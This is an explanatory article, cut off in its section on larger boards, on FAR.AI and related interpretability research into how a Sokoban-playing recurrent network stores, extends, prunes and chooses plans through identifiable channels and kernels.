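# How a Sokoban-playing neural network plans: the transition model and value function reported by FAR.AI

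## The Sokoban network and the evidence that it plans, 2019 to spring 2025

DRC(3,3) is a small recurrent neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained the network by trial and error, without supplying the rules of the game or any procedure for looking ahead, yet it learned to play as if it looked ahead. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, later trained a copy to study how it works inside. The main account of that work, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes part of an algorithm in the network's weights that resembles the search procedures of classical planning programs.

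The network is relevant to AI safety as a possible mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from its training objective. FAR.AI has presented the network as an example. Whether it is one depends partly on whether it plans at all, and until 2025 the evidence for that came from watching it play.

### The game, and what a search needs

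Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square further if nothing blocks the way. The player wins when every box stands on a target. The game is hard because the player can't pull boxes. To push a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand inside the wall, so a box in a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level is lost. Pushing a box onto a target too early can also make the level unsolvable, if the box blocks the only corridor to the other targets. On boards of arbitrary size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

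Conventional programs deal with this by search. Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm requires:

1. a representation of states;
2. a transition model, which gives the state that follows from each action;
3. a heuristic, which determines which states to expand next;
4. a value function, which determines which plan to choose once the search ends.

For example, FAR.AI used the standard search algorithm A* to compute optimal solutions to these same puzzles (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). Solving a level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor. In this search, the states are arrangements of the player and the boxes, and the transition model is the pushing rule. A* first expands the arrangement with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining.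 The estimate adds up each box's distance to its nearest target, counted in squares along rows and columns. The value of a finished plan is its length. In games such as chess, where a search must usually stop long before the game ends, the value function has to estimate how good an unfinished line of play is.

Model-based reinforcement learning builds in some of these parts. The system learns an explicit model of the rules, then runs a planning algorithm on that model. Model-free training includes neither. The network receives the board and produces a probability for each move, plus one number, the critic, which predicts future reward. Training shifts the weights in the direction (g − v)∇log π(a), where g is the reward that followed move a, v is the critic's prediction and π(a) is the probability the network gave to that move. Moves that turned out better than predicted therefore become more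 likely. Nothing in this procedure rewards the network for predicting what the board will look like after a push, so if the network contains a transition model, it developed one because that helped it earn reward.

### Inside the DRC(3,3)

FAR.AI's network takes as input an image of the board with one pixel per square, coloured by what is on that square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into a grid of the same size with 32 numbers at each square. A convolution computes each square's new number from the old numbers around it, using a small grid of learned weights called a kernel. The kernel is the same everywhere on the board. A channel is one slice of the result, a grid with a single number per square.

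Three recurrent ConvLSTM layers follow, each with 32 channels and 3×3 kernels. They give each square its own memory, and learned gates control what enters and leaves it. The network runs the three layers in order three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through all three is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

A layer's memory consists of a cell state c and a hidden state h, and the hidden state is the part that other layers read. At each tick the layer computes four gates, f, i, j and o, from the encoded board, from its own previous hidden state and from the hidden state of the layer before it. (The first layer reads the third layer's output from the previous tick.) It then updates its memory:

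c = f ⊙ c(previous) + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, at every square and in every channel. The gate f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The new content is i, which lies between −1 and 1, and j, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is added. Then tanh squeezes the cell state to between −1 and 1, and o scales the result before other layers use it. In FAR.AI's version, o also lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse a value's sign as well as shrink it.

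A 3×3 kernel reaches only adjacent squares, so a signal can travel through these kernels by one square per layer and at most nine per move. The network therefore has to build a long route piece by piece. A shortcut feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board into later computation, but these summaries contain no positions. After the third tick, a small fully connected network with 256 hidden units converts the last layer's output into the move probabilities and the critic's value estimate.

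The training levels come from Boxoban, which Guez's team generated and released. Each level is a 10×10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. FAR.AI trained on the 900,000 levels of the "unfiltered" set for about 2 billion game steps. Two harder sets are for testing. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a weaker network, with its memory wiped at every step, had failed in ten attempts. For the hard set, they kept 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) had failed ten times.

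The reward is −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level. A 30-step solution, the median length for the training levels, therefore earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points on a level with four boxes. At the end of training, the network solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

Two figures in the original paper differ from FAR.AI's. Its appendix gives a step penalty of −0.01, and it lists 2.04 million parameters, while FAR.AI's copy of the network has 1,285,125. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues asked the original team about the parameter counts and learned that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

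### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning, testing for three abilities a planner should have: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and benefiting from extra time. Many definitions of planning instead require explicit deliberation with a model, which rules out model-free networks. Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions would exclude even a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, just because of how it works internally.

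The DRC(3,3) did better than networks whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. In the same setup, I2A, which simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%, and a network shaped like a search tree solved 57%. When trained only on boards with four boxes, the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance on boards with seven, while a version with one layer and one tick lost 18.5%. The DRC(3,3) also generalized better from limited data. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for the smaller version.

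These results show a capable network, but a very good recogniser of patterns might produce them too. The third test is more specific to planning. The experimenters forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It saw the same board throughout and its weights did not change, so all it gained was computation. On medium levels the solve rate rose by about 5%, averaged over five networks and 5,000 levels. A recurrent network without the convolutional structure showed no such gain. (Taufeeque and colleagues put this result at 4.7% for ten repeats. The original gives only the rounded figure, and 4.7 appears to come from FAR.AI's own replication, which reached it with six.)

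A gain from extra time shows that the network computes something iteratively and that more iterations help. It doesn't by itself show search, because the network could get the same gain by repeatedly refining its representation of the board without considering any candidate plans.

### Pacing

FAR.AI's 2024 work also studied behaviour, but much more closely. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues released their retrained network and its code, and repeated the waiting experiment on 50,000 medium levels. They fed in the first observation several times before letting the network move, and called each repeat a thinking step. The solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% at six thinking steps and then stopped improving. With the extra steps, 6.87% of levels went from unsolved to solved, and 2.23% went from solved to unsolved.

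In the newly solved levels, the first three boxes reached their targets later with thinking steps than without them, and the fourth reached its target earlier. In one such level, the network without thinking steps began by pushing one box a square to the right and then went back for another. By then, a third box could no longer reach its target. After thinking steps, the network moved the boxes in a workable order. This is what one would expect if extra computation lets the network look further ahead instead of opening greedily. It fits planning better than sharper perception, though it does not rule out the latter. A greedy opening may even be the better choice on average, as the researchers point out, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and most levels can still be solved after a hasty start.

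They also noticed that the network sometimes wandered before touching a box, and suspected that it was gaining time to compute. To test this, they looked for cycles, stretches of play that return the game to an earlier state. Because Sokoban has no chance or hidden information, a cycle changes only the network's memory, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level. When the experimenters made the network take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of those early cycles disappeared, compared with 60% for the one-layer, one-tick network.

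To test cycles anywhere in a level, the researchers replaced each cycle of N steps with N thinking steps, in which the network stood still. They did this for 13,702 cycles, after discarding those that merely revisited the states of another. In 82.39% of cases, no new cycle began during the next N steps. *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR.AI's own summary (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports that 82.39% of cycles disappeared, which is looser than what the experiment measured. The figure is also hard to interpret because cycles are uncommon once a level is under way, and the appendix on cycles doesn't report how often a second cycle follows when the first is left in place. A second result is more convincing. In at least 60% of levels, the network went through exactly the same states for at least 30 steps after the substitution as it had after the real cycle. Standing still had the same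 effect as walking in a circle, so what mattered about the cycle was the time it took.

Training also seems to encourage this use of time. The benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps, then kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The authors guess that the network came to find medium levels easier and learned to pace when it needed to, so imposed thinking steps would add less. None of this evidence showed what happens inside the network, and FAR.AI conceded in its summary that the details of the planning process "remain mysterious".

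### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), a separate group from FAR.AI, were the first to study the internals of this kind of network. They started from the doubt raised above, that something other than planning might produce planning-like play. They defined an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps instead of 2 billion, so their findings are about a network with the same architecture as FAR.AI's but trained separately.

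They guessed that a network built from local convolutions would store its plan square by square, so they looked for two facts at each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict these facts from the network's cell state. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers at a single square and has 160 weights, too few to work out a solution by itself. The training data came from 3,000 episodes of play and the test data from 1,000 more. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

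The probes that read the network's memory did far better than those that read the board. The score was macro F1, which weights the five answers equally, so a probe could not score well by answering "never" for every square. Letting a probe read a 3×3 patch of memory helped very little, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. The probes' answers, drawn as arrows over the whole board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

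These arrows changed as the network computed. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes' score rose steadily during five thinking steps (15 ticks). In individual levels, the routes seemed to lengthen forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel form of bidirectional search. In other levels, a short route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that actually worked. This is their evidence that the network evaluates plans, and it is the weakest part of their argument. The levels are chosen examples, and the rising score shows that the stored arrows come to agree with the moves the network later makes. That would also happen if the network settled on a plan without comparing it to an alternative.

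The evidence that the plans affect the network's behaviour is much firmer. A linear probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that vector to the memory at a square should make the network treat the answer as true there. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each of two types, all with a short route and a long one, and made eight rotated and reflected copies of each design. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

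| Layer altered | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Steering a box was harder than steering the player. The random vectors sometimes worked, but the trained ones did better in every layer. The trained vectors worked less well without the "never" marks, especially for the player's route, so part of the effect comes from ruling out the alternative.

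A further experiment connected these arrows to the older finding about thinking time. It used 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target immediately blocks the corridor. The network solved none of these levels unaided and most of them with thinking steps. It could also solve them without thinking steps when the experimenters wrote a single arrow into its memory, such as one that moved the near box out of the way. The inserted piece of plan could replace the computation that would normally have produced it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking time only improves the network's perception of the board.

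By the spring of 2025, there was good evidence that a DRC stores plans and acts on them, but much weaker evidence that it searches. A probe combines all 32 channels of a layer into one prediction, so it does not show which of them carry the plan (the "path channels" of FAR.AI's later paper). It also does not show which kernels extend a route by a square or stop it at a wall. The idea that plans grow from both ends was an impression from pictures. When two routes to the same box were open, nobody could identify the weights that made the network choose one over the other.

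## June 2025: where the network stores its plan

In June 2025 FAR.AI's researchers published a study of the network's individual channels. The three recurrent layers have only 96 channels in total, so a person can look at every one. The researchers concluded that 59 of them hold the plan, in a form people can read without training a probe. A strong activation at a square in one of these channels means that a box, or the agent, will later leave that square in a particular direction.

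These activations belong to the hidden state h. Bush and colleagues had probed the cell state c, but the network depends on c much less. When the FAR.AI team replaced c with its average value at the start of every move, performance fell by 21.28%. Doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level. The two states look similar, so Bush and colleagues were probably probing a close copy of the same plan.

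### Labelling the channels

Several standard tools did not work well on this network. The researchers tried pruning, which deletes weights to leave a smaller network with the same behaviour, and automated circuit discovery, which removes connections to find the ones a behaviour depends on. They also tried writing out the supposed algorithm as an explicit causal graph.

A fourth tool, the sparse autoencoder, failed in a more informative way. It represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which helps when a network mixes several concepts in each neuron. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an expanded version of FAR.AI's behavioural study, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 hidden-state numbers at each square. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as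 a single channel. For features about the agent's next move, the single channels had F1 scores 5.9 points higher on average than the autoencoder features. Since the channels showed little mixing of concepts, it was reasonable to study them one by one.

The researchers viewed the channels' activations as images and found that many were offset from the board. For example, a channel might mark every target one square above its real position. This does not harm the network, because later kernels can shift the image back. To measure the offsets, the researchers used linear regression, which predicts a channel's activation at a square as a weighted sum of facts about that square. Five facts describe what the square holds now: the agent, bare floor, a box off target, a box on target or an empty target. Twelve describe the future. For each of the four directions, they cover whether a box will leave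 the square that way, whether the agent will, and whether the agent's next move is in that direction. For each of the 96 channels, the researchers repeated the regression for every shift of up to two squares along rows and columns (25 in all), kept the shift with the smallest error and checked the result by eye.

The regressions also roughly measure how well the labels fit. The last two columns of the table show the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, first with all 17 facts and then with only the five about the present.

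| Group | Channels | What an activation indicates | All facts | Present only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in one given direction | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent-movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in one given direction | 0.51* | 0.13* |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of directions, or of box and agent moves | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Grid-next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at its own square | * | * |
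| Pooled-next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on the whole board | * | * |
| Entity | 8 | Where the agent, boxes or targets are now | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing clear | 0.40 | 0.16 |

\* The researchers averaged the next-action channels together with the agent-movement channels.

The present board explains most of the activity in the entity channels but little in the box-movement channels, which fits the labels. But a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of the gap may arise because the future facts in the test cover only moves that the agent went on to make, while the researchers' notes suggest that a few channels also show routes it never took. A channel with a low correlation can still be important. The grid-next-action channel for "up" scored 0.15, yet editing the channels in its group changes the agent's next move with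 high accuracy. The labels therefore depend more on the interventions described below than on the regression.

### Path channels

The first three groups in the table are the path channels, 59 in total. Suppose a box stands on square A. Squares B and C lie directly below it, D and E lie to the right of C, and E is a target. The agent can solve this level by pushing the box down twice and then right twice. The hidden state represents this plan with strong activations at A and B in a box-down channel and at C and D in a box-right channel. Neither channel is active at E, because the box will stay there. One can read the plan by starting at the box and following the directions from square to square.

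Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this a state-action representation in their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. Each entry pairs a possible state, such as a box on square B, with an action, such as pushing it down. The entry doesn't identify the box, so if two boxes will pass over B, the same channel serves for both.

A strong activation can also be negative. In channel L1H17 (layers and channels are numbered from zero), a large negative value marks a square from which a box will move down. The combined channels are harder to interpret. One of them marks squares from which a box will soon move, whatever the direction.

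Each direction has several box-movement channels: three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The researchers give two reasons why this redundancy is useful. First, it speeds up planning. A kernel carries an activation only one square at a time, but copies of the path in successive layers let a route grow by several squares within a single move. Second, it lets the network store near and distant moves in separate channels.

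### Near and distant moves

Short-term channels cover moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The researchers found these ranges by calculating a measure called AUC separately for moves at different distances in the future. AUC is the probability that a channel is more active at a square where a given move will happen than at one where it won't.

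The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when a route crosses the same square twice. Suppose a box must go right from a square now and a box must go down from it 20 moves later. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so if both moves were stored there, one would erase the other. Even if both survived, nothing would show which came first. The network stores the later move in a long-term channel, where this suppression doesn't apply.

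The later move then has to pass into a short-term channel at the right time. The researchers traced this for L1H17, the short-term box-down channel, by averaging its inputs over squares where a box went right and a box later went down. Before the push to the right, the short-term box-right channel sends a strong negative signal to L1H17's gate j, which controls how much new content enters the memory. The long-term box-down channel is already feeding L1H17's output gate o, but this has no effect while j is almost closed. Once the agent makes the push, the box-right activation at that square disappears, j opens, and the downward move appears in L1H17.

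The network removes each step from its plan once the agent has completed it. Some of the encoder's kernels respond to the agent or a box, and their input to the path channels has the opposite sign to the plan's. When a new image of the board shows the agent and box in new positions, this input cancels the completed step, which makes room for whatever the long-term channels hold for that square.

### From the plan to the next move

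The network derives the agent's route from the box's route. To push a box down, the agent must stand directly above it, so the kernels leading from box-down to agent-down channels copy each activation one square up. In the example, box-down activations at A and B produce agent-down activations at the square above A and at A. The box-down channel L1H17 is negative where a box will move down, and its kernels make both i and o negative in the agent-down channel L1H18. The new content i ⊙ j is then negative, and multiplying its tanh by the negative o gives a positive activation.

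Copying covers only the pushes. After the second push, the agent stands on B with the box below it on C. To push the box right, the agent must step left and then down to reach the square left of C. The agent-movement channels supply these steps by extending their own paths, much as the box channels do.

Four grid-next-action channels in the last layer, one for each direction, then pick out a single move from the whole route. They copy the agent-movement channels, and some of their gates subtract box-movement channels from agent-movement ones, with a slight displacement, so that the activations cancel everywhere except at the agent's square. Each channel also suppresses the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active at that square.

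The shortcut, which feeds each channel's maximum over the board into later computation, then spreads this value across an entire pooled-next-action channel. This discards the position, but only the direction matters at this point. At the third tick, the final fully connected network reads off the move.

Each label describes a channel's main role, but at least one channel has a second role. L2H27 is the pooled-next-action channel for "left" at the third tick. At the first tick, it marks the agent's position, which helps the grid-next-action channels find the right square.

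### Editing the plan

If the labels are right, editing a path channel should redirect the agent. The researchers edited activations to indicate a different move and counted how often the agent made it. They compared the results with those for the probes that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had trained on the same network.

| Type of move | Channel edits | Probe edits, best case | Probe edits, average |
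|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The FAR.AI paper compares the channels with the probes' best-case figures, which are the most favourable to the probes. The averages come from about 24,000 attempts on hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their edits tended to fail when the new direction would have left a box stuck against a wall, so for the best case they tried all three alternative directions at each of about 8,000 points and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious deadlock. The channels' lead over the probes' best-case figure is small for boxes, where the probe result has a margin of error of 2.5 points, and much larger for agent moves.

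Agent edits do worse with either method because the agent's route depends on the boxes' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. When they built a level with one box beside a target and two equally good walking routes, editing the agent's directions determined which route the agent took. In levels with more viable paths, those edits had less influence, and editing the box directions worked better. The wiring described above would produce this pattern, because an edit to an agent-movement channel leaves the box plan intact, and the box plan keeps feeding both the agent-movement channels and the channels that select the next move.

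The agent probe predicted where the agent would go with an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it changed the agent's direction only 7.1% of the time on average. A probe can predict behavior well without being useful for controlling it, because it learns to weight any channel that correlates with the answer, whether or not the rest of the network uses that channel to make the decision. For example, boxes tend to move towards targets, so a channel that only marks targets can help a probe predict pushes.

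The problem carries over when the probe guides an edit. If p is the probe's vector of weights for a direction and h the vector of activations at a square, the smallest change that raises the probe's score p·h to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

This formula changes each channel in proportion to its weight in the probe. If a probe gives equal weight to two channels that always rise and fall together, but only one of them affects the agent's move, half of the change goes to the wrong channel. A larger α increases the useful change, but it also disturbs the other channel more, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values could make the agent act at random. Editing a path channel directly avoids changing the irrelevant channel.

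### Erasing the plan

The researchers also tested whether the network relies on the path channels to carry its plan from one move to the next. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could compute within a single move. On medium levels, erasing the state of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Because erasing more channels might do more damage whatever their role, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

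Erasing the memory of path channels therefore does about four times as much harm as erasing the memory of the same number of other channels. The network still solved some levels with the memory of all 59 path channels erased, presumably because nine layers of computation are enough to rebuild a short plan from the board at every move.

The 10.5% shows only that something in the other 37 channels is worth remembering, and the researchers do not identify it. It does not measure how much those channels matter. They include the pooled-next-action channels, which the network uses to select its moves but which lose little in this test because the network recomputes them at every move. The remembered information could be in the grid-next-action group, whose gates accumulate evidence for the coming move, or in the 21 unlabelled channels. The researchers call the unlabelled channels "not very useful",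 but they noted faint or partial traces of future moves in several, so some of the plan may lie outside the 59 channels. One of the 59 may also hold something other than the plan. The researchers describe it as unclear and guess that a single square in it tracks value or elapsed time.

The path channels also don't record the order in which the agent will move the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers could not explain how the network decides when to switch. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained a probe to predict which box the agent would move next. It reached an F1 score of 74.2%, but using it to edit the network changed the agent's choice in at best 15.1% of cases.

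## June 2025: how the network extends, prunes and chooses paths

Once FAR.AI's researchers knew which channels hold the plan, they could study the kernels that connect those channels. These kernels determine how a move stored at one square affects the moves stored around it, and their weights are the same on every level. Bush and colleagues had only an impression, from pictures of probe outputs, that plans grow from both ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point to the weights that make plans grow this way in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the revised version of the June paper.

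### Starting a path

The encoder's two layers only multiply and add, with no nonlinear function between them. The researchers could therefore merge the encoder with the kernel that carries its output into a gate, which gave them a single kernel running directly from the image to that gate. For the output gate o, this is

o = tanh(A ∗ x + b + other terms), with A = W ∗ E₂ ∗ E₁

Here x is the image, E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's two layers, W is the kernel from the encoder to the gate, b is a constant and ∗ means convolution. The two 4×4 kernels and the 3×3 kernel merge into one 9×9 kernel, so an object on the board can affect the gate up to about four squares away.

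For most of the box-movement channels the researchers show, the merged kernel starts path segments at both ends of a possible route. It activates squares ahead of a box or the agent, in the channel's direction, and squares behind a target. In a box-right channel, the square behind a target is the one to its left, and an activation there represents the last push, which moves the box right onto the target. In L0H17, another box-right channel, the kernel starts segments only at boxes and the agent.

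### Making it longer

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments. Suppose the channel for direction d is active at square s, meaning that a box will leave s in that direction. Write s + d for the next square in direction d and s − d for the square on the opposite side. In idealised form, the kernels add activation in four places, where d′ is a direction at right angles to d:

| Kernel | Where it adds activation | Why |
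|---|---|---|
| Straight, forward | Channel d at s + d | The box arrives there and can keep going |
| Straight, backward | Channel d at s − d | The box may have come from there by an identical push |
| Turn, forward | Channel d′ at s + d | The box arrives there and can turn |
| Turn, backward | Channel d′ at s − d′ | The box may have come from there before turning |

In the earlier example, a box on A must go down through B to C, then right through D to the target on E. The encoder starts box-down at A and box-right at D. The forward kernel extends box-down from A to B, and the backward kernel extends box-right from D to C. Turning forward from B gives box-right at C, and turning backward from C gives box-down at B, so the two segments support each other where they meet. A single turn kernel does both turns.

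The straight kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. The researchers' ICLR slides describe the same order, with a plan first growing along each direction and then adding turns near walls or near squares where a path in a perpendicular direction is active. At this stage the network can hold several candidate routes. The researchers' notes describe one combined channel, L1H25, as showing all possible paths that lead to targets, and suggest that it is probably searching during the first steps.

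The clean pattern in the table is an average of many kernels. When the researchers displayed the individual kernels between box-down channels, many matched the pattern but most did not, and they write that most of the others shift it or add a square or two. The extension is therefore the combined effect of many imperfect kernels. The researchers also found plan extension kernels in four other networks that they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run.

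### Stopping it and clearing used steps

On their own, these kernels would extend a path through walls and past targets. Negative signals prevent this, coming either directly from the encoder or from the entity channels, which mark fixed features such as targets. The researchers traced one case in L1H13, a box-right channel that receives a finished path from L0H17. The forward and backward kernels spread activation beyond the ends of the path, around the box and onto the target. Negative values from the encoder and the target channels cancel the activation at those squares.

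The stopping signals also help keep the plan up to date during play. When the image changes after a push, the encoder cancels the completed step. The backward kernel could then restore that step from the next one in the path, but the stopping signals, which now come from the new positions of the agent and the box, prevent this.

### A partial transition model

The June paper argues that the extension kernels make up a transition model, because they encode where a box or the agent ends up after a move. The stopping signals add the rule that boxes can't be pushed into walls. The revised abstract makes the narrower claim that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model".

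The transition model in a conventional search gives the whole arrangement of the board after each action. An open 8×8 area allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. One set of box-movement channels, with one channel per direction, has only 256 entries for the same area, and none of them shows where the other boxes will be when a given box moves.

The extension kernels lengthen each box's route separately, without simulating intermediate boards. A conventional search would plan a second box's route on the board as it stands after the first box is pushed, because that push can open or close a corridor. Once a box has actually moved, the next image shows the result, so the network doesn't have to predict it. The kernels also extend a box's path without checking that the agent can get behind the box to push it. The agent-movement channels search for a way round, using their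 own extension kernels, which stop at boxes and at the agent.

A DRC can still handle some of these interactions. When given thinking steps, Bush and colleagues' network solved most of the levels in which an early push would have blocked a corridor. The extension and stopping kernels alone do not explain how it did so.

### Choosing between two equal routes

When a box has two open routes, the network chooses one through the suppression between short-term channels mentioned earlier. At each square, the strongest direction suppresses the others, partly by closing their gate j. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

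To test how the network chooses between paths, FAR.AI built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes start at the box's square, where box-down and box-right compete. At first the two routes have similar activations, with one slightly stronger. During steps 1 and 2, which have three ticks each, the stronger route takes over and the other disappears. Box-down wins, so the network plans to push the box down first.

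A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a small lead can grow. Suppose each tick multiplies an activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other activation's previous value. Box-down starts at 0.52 and box-right at 0.48. After one tick they are at 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.66 and 0.34, then 0.82 and 0.18. At the fifth tick, box-right falls below zero. The lead doubles with each tick, so the initial difference of 0.04 decides the outcome within two game moves.

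The researchers then set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, as they would in the calculation without the subtraction. This is good evidence that the network uses these weights to choose between the routes, although it comes from one level designed for the purpose. The network seems to make a related selection when it derives the agent's route from the box's. The kernel that copies box-down moves into an agent-down channel has weights of opposite sign at its lower corners, which helps select one of several parallel paths.

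### Backing out of a dead end

Competition between directions can also send a path the wrong way, because the straight kernels are stronger even when the straight route leads nowhere. The researchers used a 20×20 level with three important points, D1, D2 and D3, to study how the network recovers.

The network starts one chain at the box and another at the target. The chain from the target grows backward, opposite to the direction the box would travel. When it grows upward, a box on the newest square would have to move down to follow the path to the target, so the network stores the chain as "box down". Likewise, it stores a chain that grows to the left as "box right".

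At D1 the chain can continue up or turn left. Continuing up activates box-down and turning left activates box-right. Box-down is much stronger because of the larger straight weights, so it wins and the chain continues up to D2, where it meets a wall. There it turns into a long-term box-right channel, L2H9, and grows until it meets another wall at D3, at about step 5. (The paper says that the chain "turns right" at D2, which presumably refers to the box's future pushes, since a backward chain of box-right moves grows to the left.)

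The wall at D3 makes the output gate o strongly negative, which turns the hidden state there negative. The forward kernel of L2H9 normally lengthens a path that starts at a box by carrying a positive activation one square to the right. Here it carries the negative value to the right, from D3 back towards D2, and erases the chain on the way. As the suppression spreads, box-down weakens at D1 until box-right can become active there. The chain then grows along the other branch and joins the one coming from the box. By step 9 the network has a correct route.

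The same two straight kernels therefore both build paths and remove them. Whichever end of a path meets an obstacle, one of the kernels points back along the path and can carry the negative signal. A conventional depth-first search backtracks by keeping a record of untried branches and returning to the most recent one. This mechanism does not need that record, because the unused direction at D1 is still available and becomes active when the competing direction weakens.

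FAR.AI had already found a simpler version of this in a network that solved mazes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports work from February 2023 on a recurrent convolutional network that spreads negative values from the dead ends of a maze. Once these values fill all but one branch at a junction, they spread through the junction, until only the route between the two goals is left unfilled. That result started the research on the Sokoban network.

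To test whether the negative values cause the pruning, the researchers replaced those at the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The network stopped backtracking, and its plan ran through the wall. They then repeated the test on moves from 512 levels, selecting cases in which a stored move lost more than half of its activation in a single step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative in the path channel. They made the neighbour's activation positive and counted a success if the stored move no longer weakened. This worked in 85.1% of cases (±5.0 points) for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) for short-term channels.

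The researchers say the gap arises because negative values in short-term channels also play a role in the winner-takes-all mechanism and in avoiding deadlocks. A move that weakens because another direction has beaten it would not recover when its neighbour becomes positive. They expect that removing such cases from the sample would improve the short-term figure, which is plausible, but they do not report testing this.

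The test may also overstate how often negative neighbours weaken a stored move. Making a negative value positive removes the suppression, but it also adds support, because the extension kernels carry positive values too. That support could preserve the move even if something else had been weakening it. Setting the neighbour to zero would have separated the two effects. Even so, the tests together are stronger evidence of search than the behavioural evidence was. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out that the network was using "multi-step heuristics". On the 20×20 level, the network extends a route, hits an obstacle, abandons the route and tries another, and the researchers can stop this by changing a few values.

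### Larger boards

The researchers also used their account to fix a failure. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, and although it can solve some larger ones, it fails on simple levels if they are large enough. It solves a zig-zag of long alleys at sizes up to 15×15 but fails from 16×16 onward. It solves the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

The network needs a different readout for its moves on these boards. Its convolutional layers work on a board of any size, but the final fully connected network has separate weights for each of the 10×10 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a probe from their 2024 study, which reads the next move from the last layer's hidden state. The probe has 135 parameters, compared with about 0.8 million in the part it replaces, and predicts the next move with 77.9% accuracy. It can probably be this small because the pooled-next-action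 channels mark the chosen move on every square, so the probe doesn't need to know where the agent is. But the probe gets more than a fifth of moves wrong, so it could cause the network to fail on a large board even if the plan is good.

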